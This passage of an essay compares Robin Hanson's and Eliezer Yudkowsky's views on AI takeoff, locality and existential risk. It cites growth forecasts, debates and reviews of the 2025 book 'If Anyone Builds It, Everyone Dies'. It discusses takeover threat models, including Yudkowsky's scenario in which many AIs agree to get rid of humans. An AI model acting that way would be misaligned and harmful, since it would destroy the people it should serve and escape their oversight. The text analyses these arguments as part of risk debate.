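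In a 2023 essay quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, Hanson named three things he considered rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for a long time. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a commenter pointed out that the first two are probably linked, since an AI that could improve itself would also tend to advance quickly. If the second always led to the first, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

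Hanson still expects enormous growth eventually. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that, if past trends continue, sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. That growth rate is a little slower than the one he forecast in 2008.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

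In July 2024 Hanson debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who wanted to continue the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira said that Hanson put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Shapira, who described his position as similar to Yudkowsky's, put it at around 50%.

### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky's fear of AI never depended entirely on one project pulling ahead. In 2008 he also considered a world in which many AIs trade their improvements and advance together. Biological humans couldn't install those improvements, so he compared them to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. He thought the AIs could easily agree to get rid of such slow, unproductive neighbours. Hanson answered that the AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace with one another, and that exterminating humans without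 damaging those institutions would be far from easy.

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doesn't depend on a single dominant project either. According to *Book Review*, its central claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods close to the current ones. *More Was Possible*, a more critical review in Asterisk, finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the story that Yudkowsky's circle developed between 2005 and 2008.

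Locality therefore matters more to Hanson's position than to Yudkowsky's. If Hanson became convinced that one project would leave the rest of the world behind, he would lose one of his main reasons for thinking that the usual laws and markets could cope. Yudkowsky would still expect a takeover if he became convinced that no project would pull far ahead, but he would expect it to involve many AIs instead of one.

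It is unclear whether Hanson or Yudkowsky would accept the parameterized models as a fair statement of his view. Hanson argued in 2013 that ideas about AI growth should come mainly from the economics of growth, the source of r and σ. But a model with one research effort leaves out competition, which he considered the main issue. Yudkowsky called for precise growth curves in the same year, but his 2008 complaint that Hanson's models added workers without improving minds also applies to many recent models.
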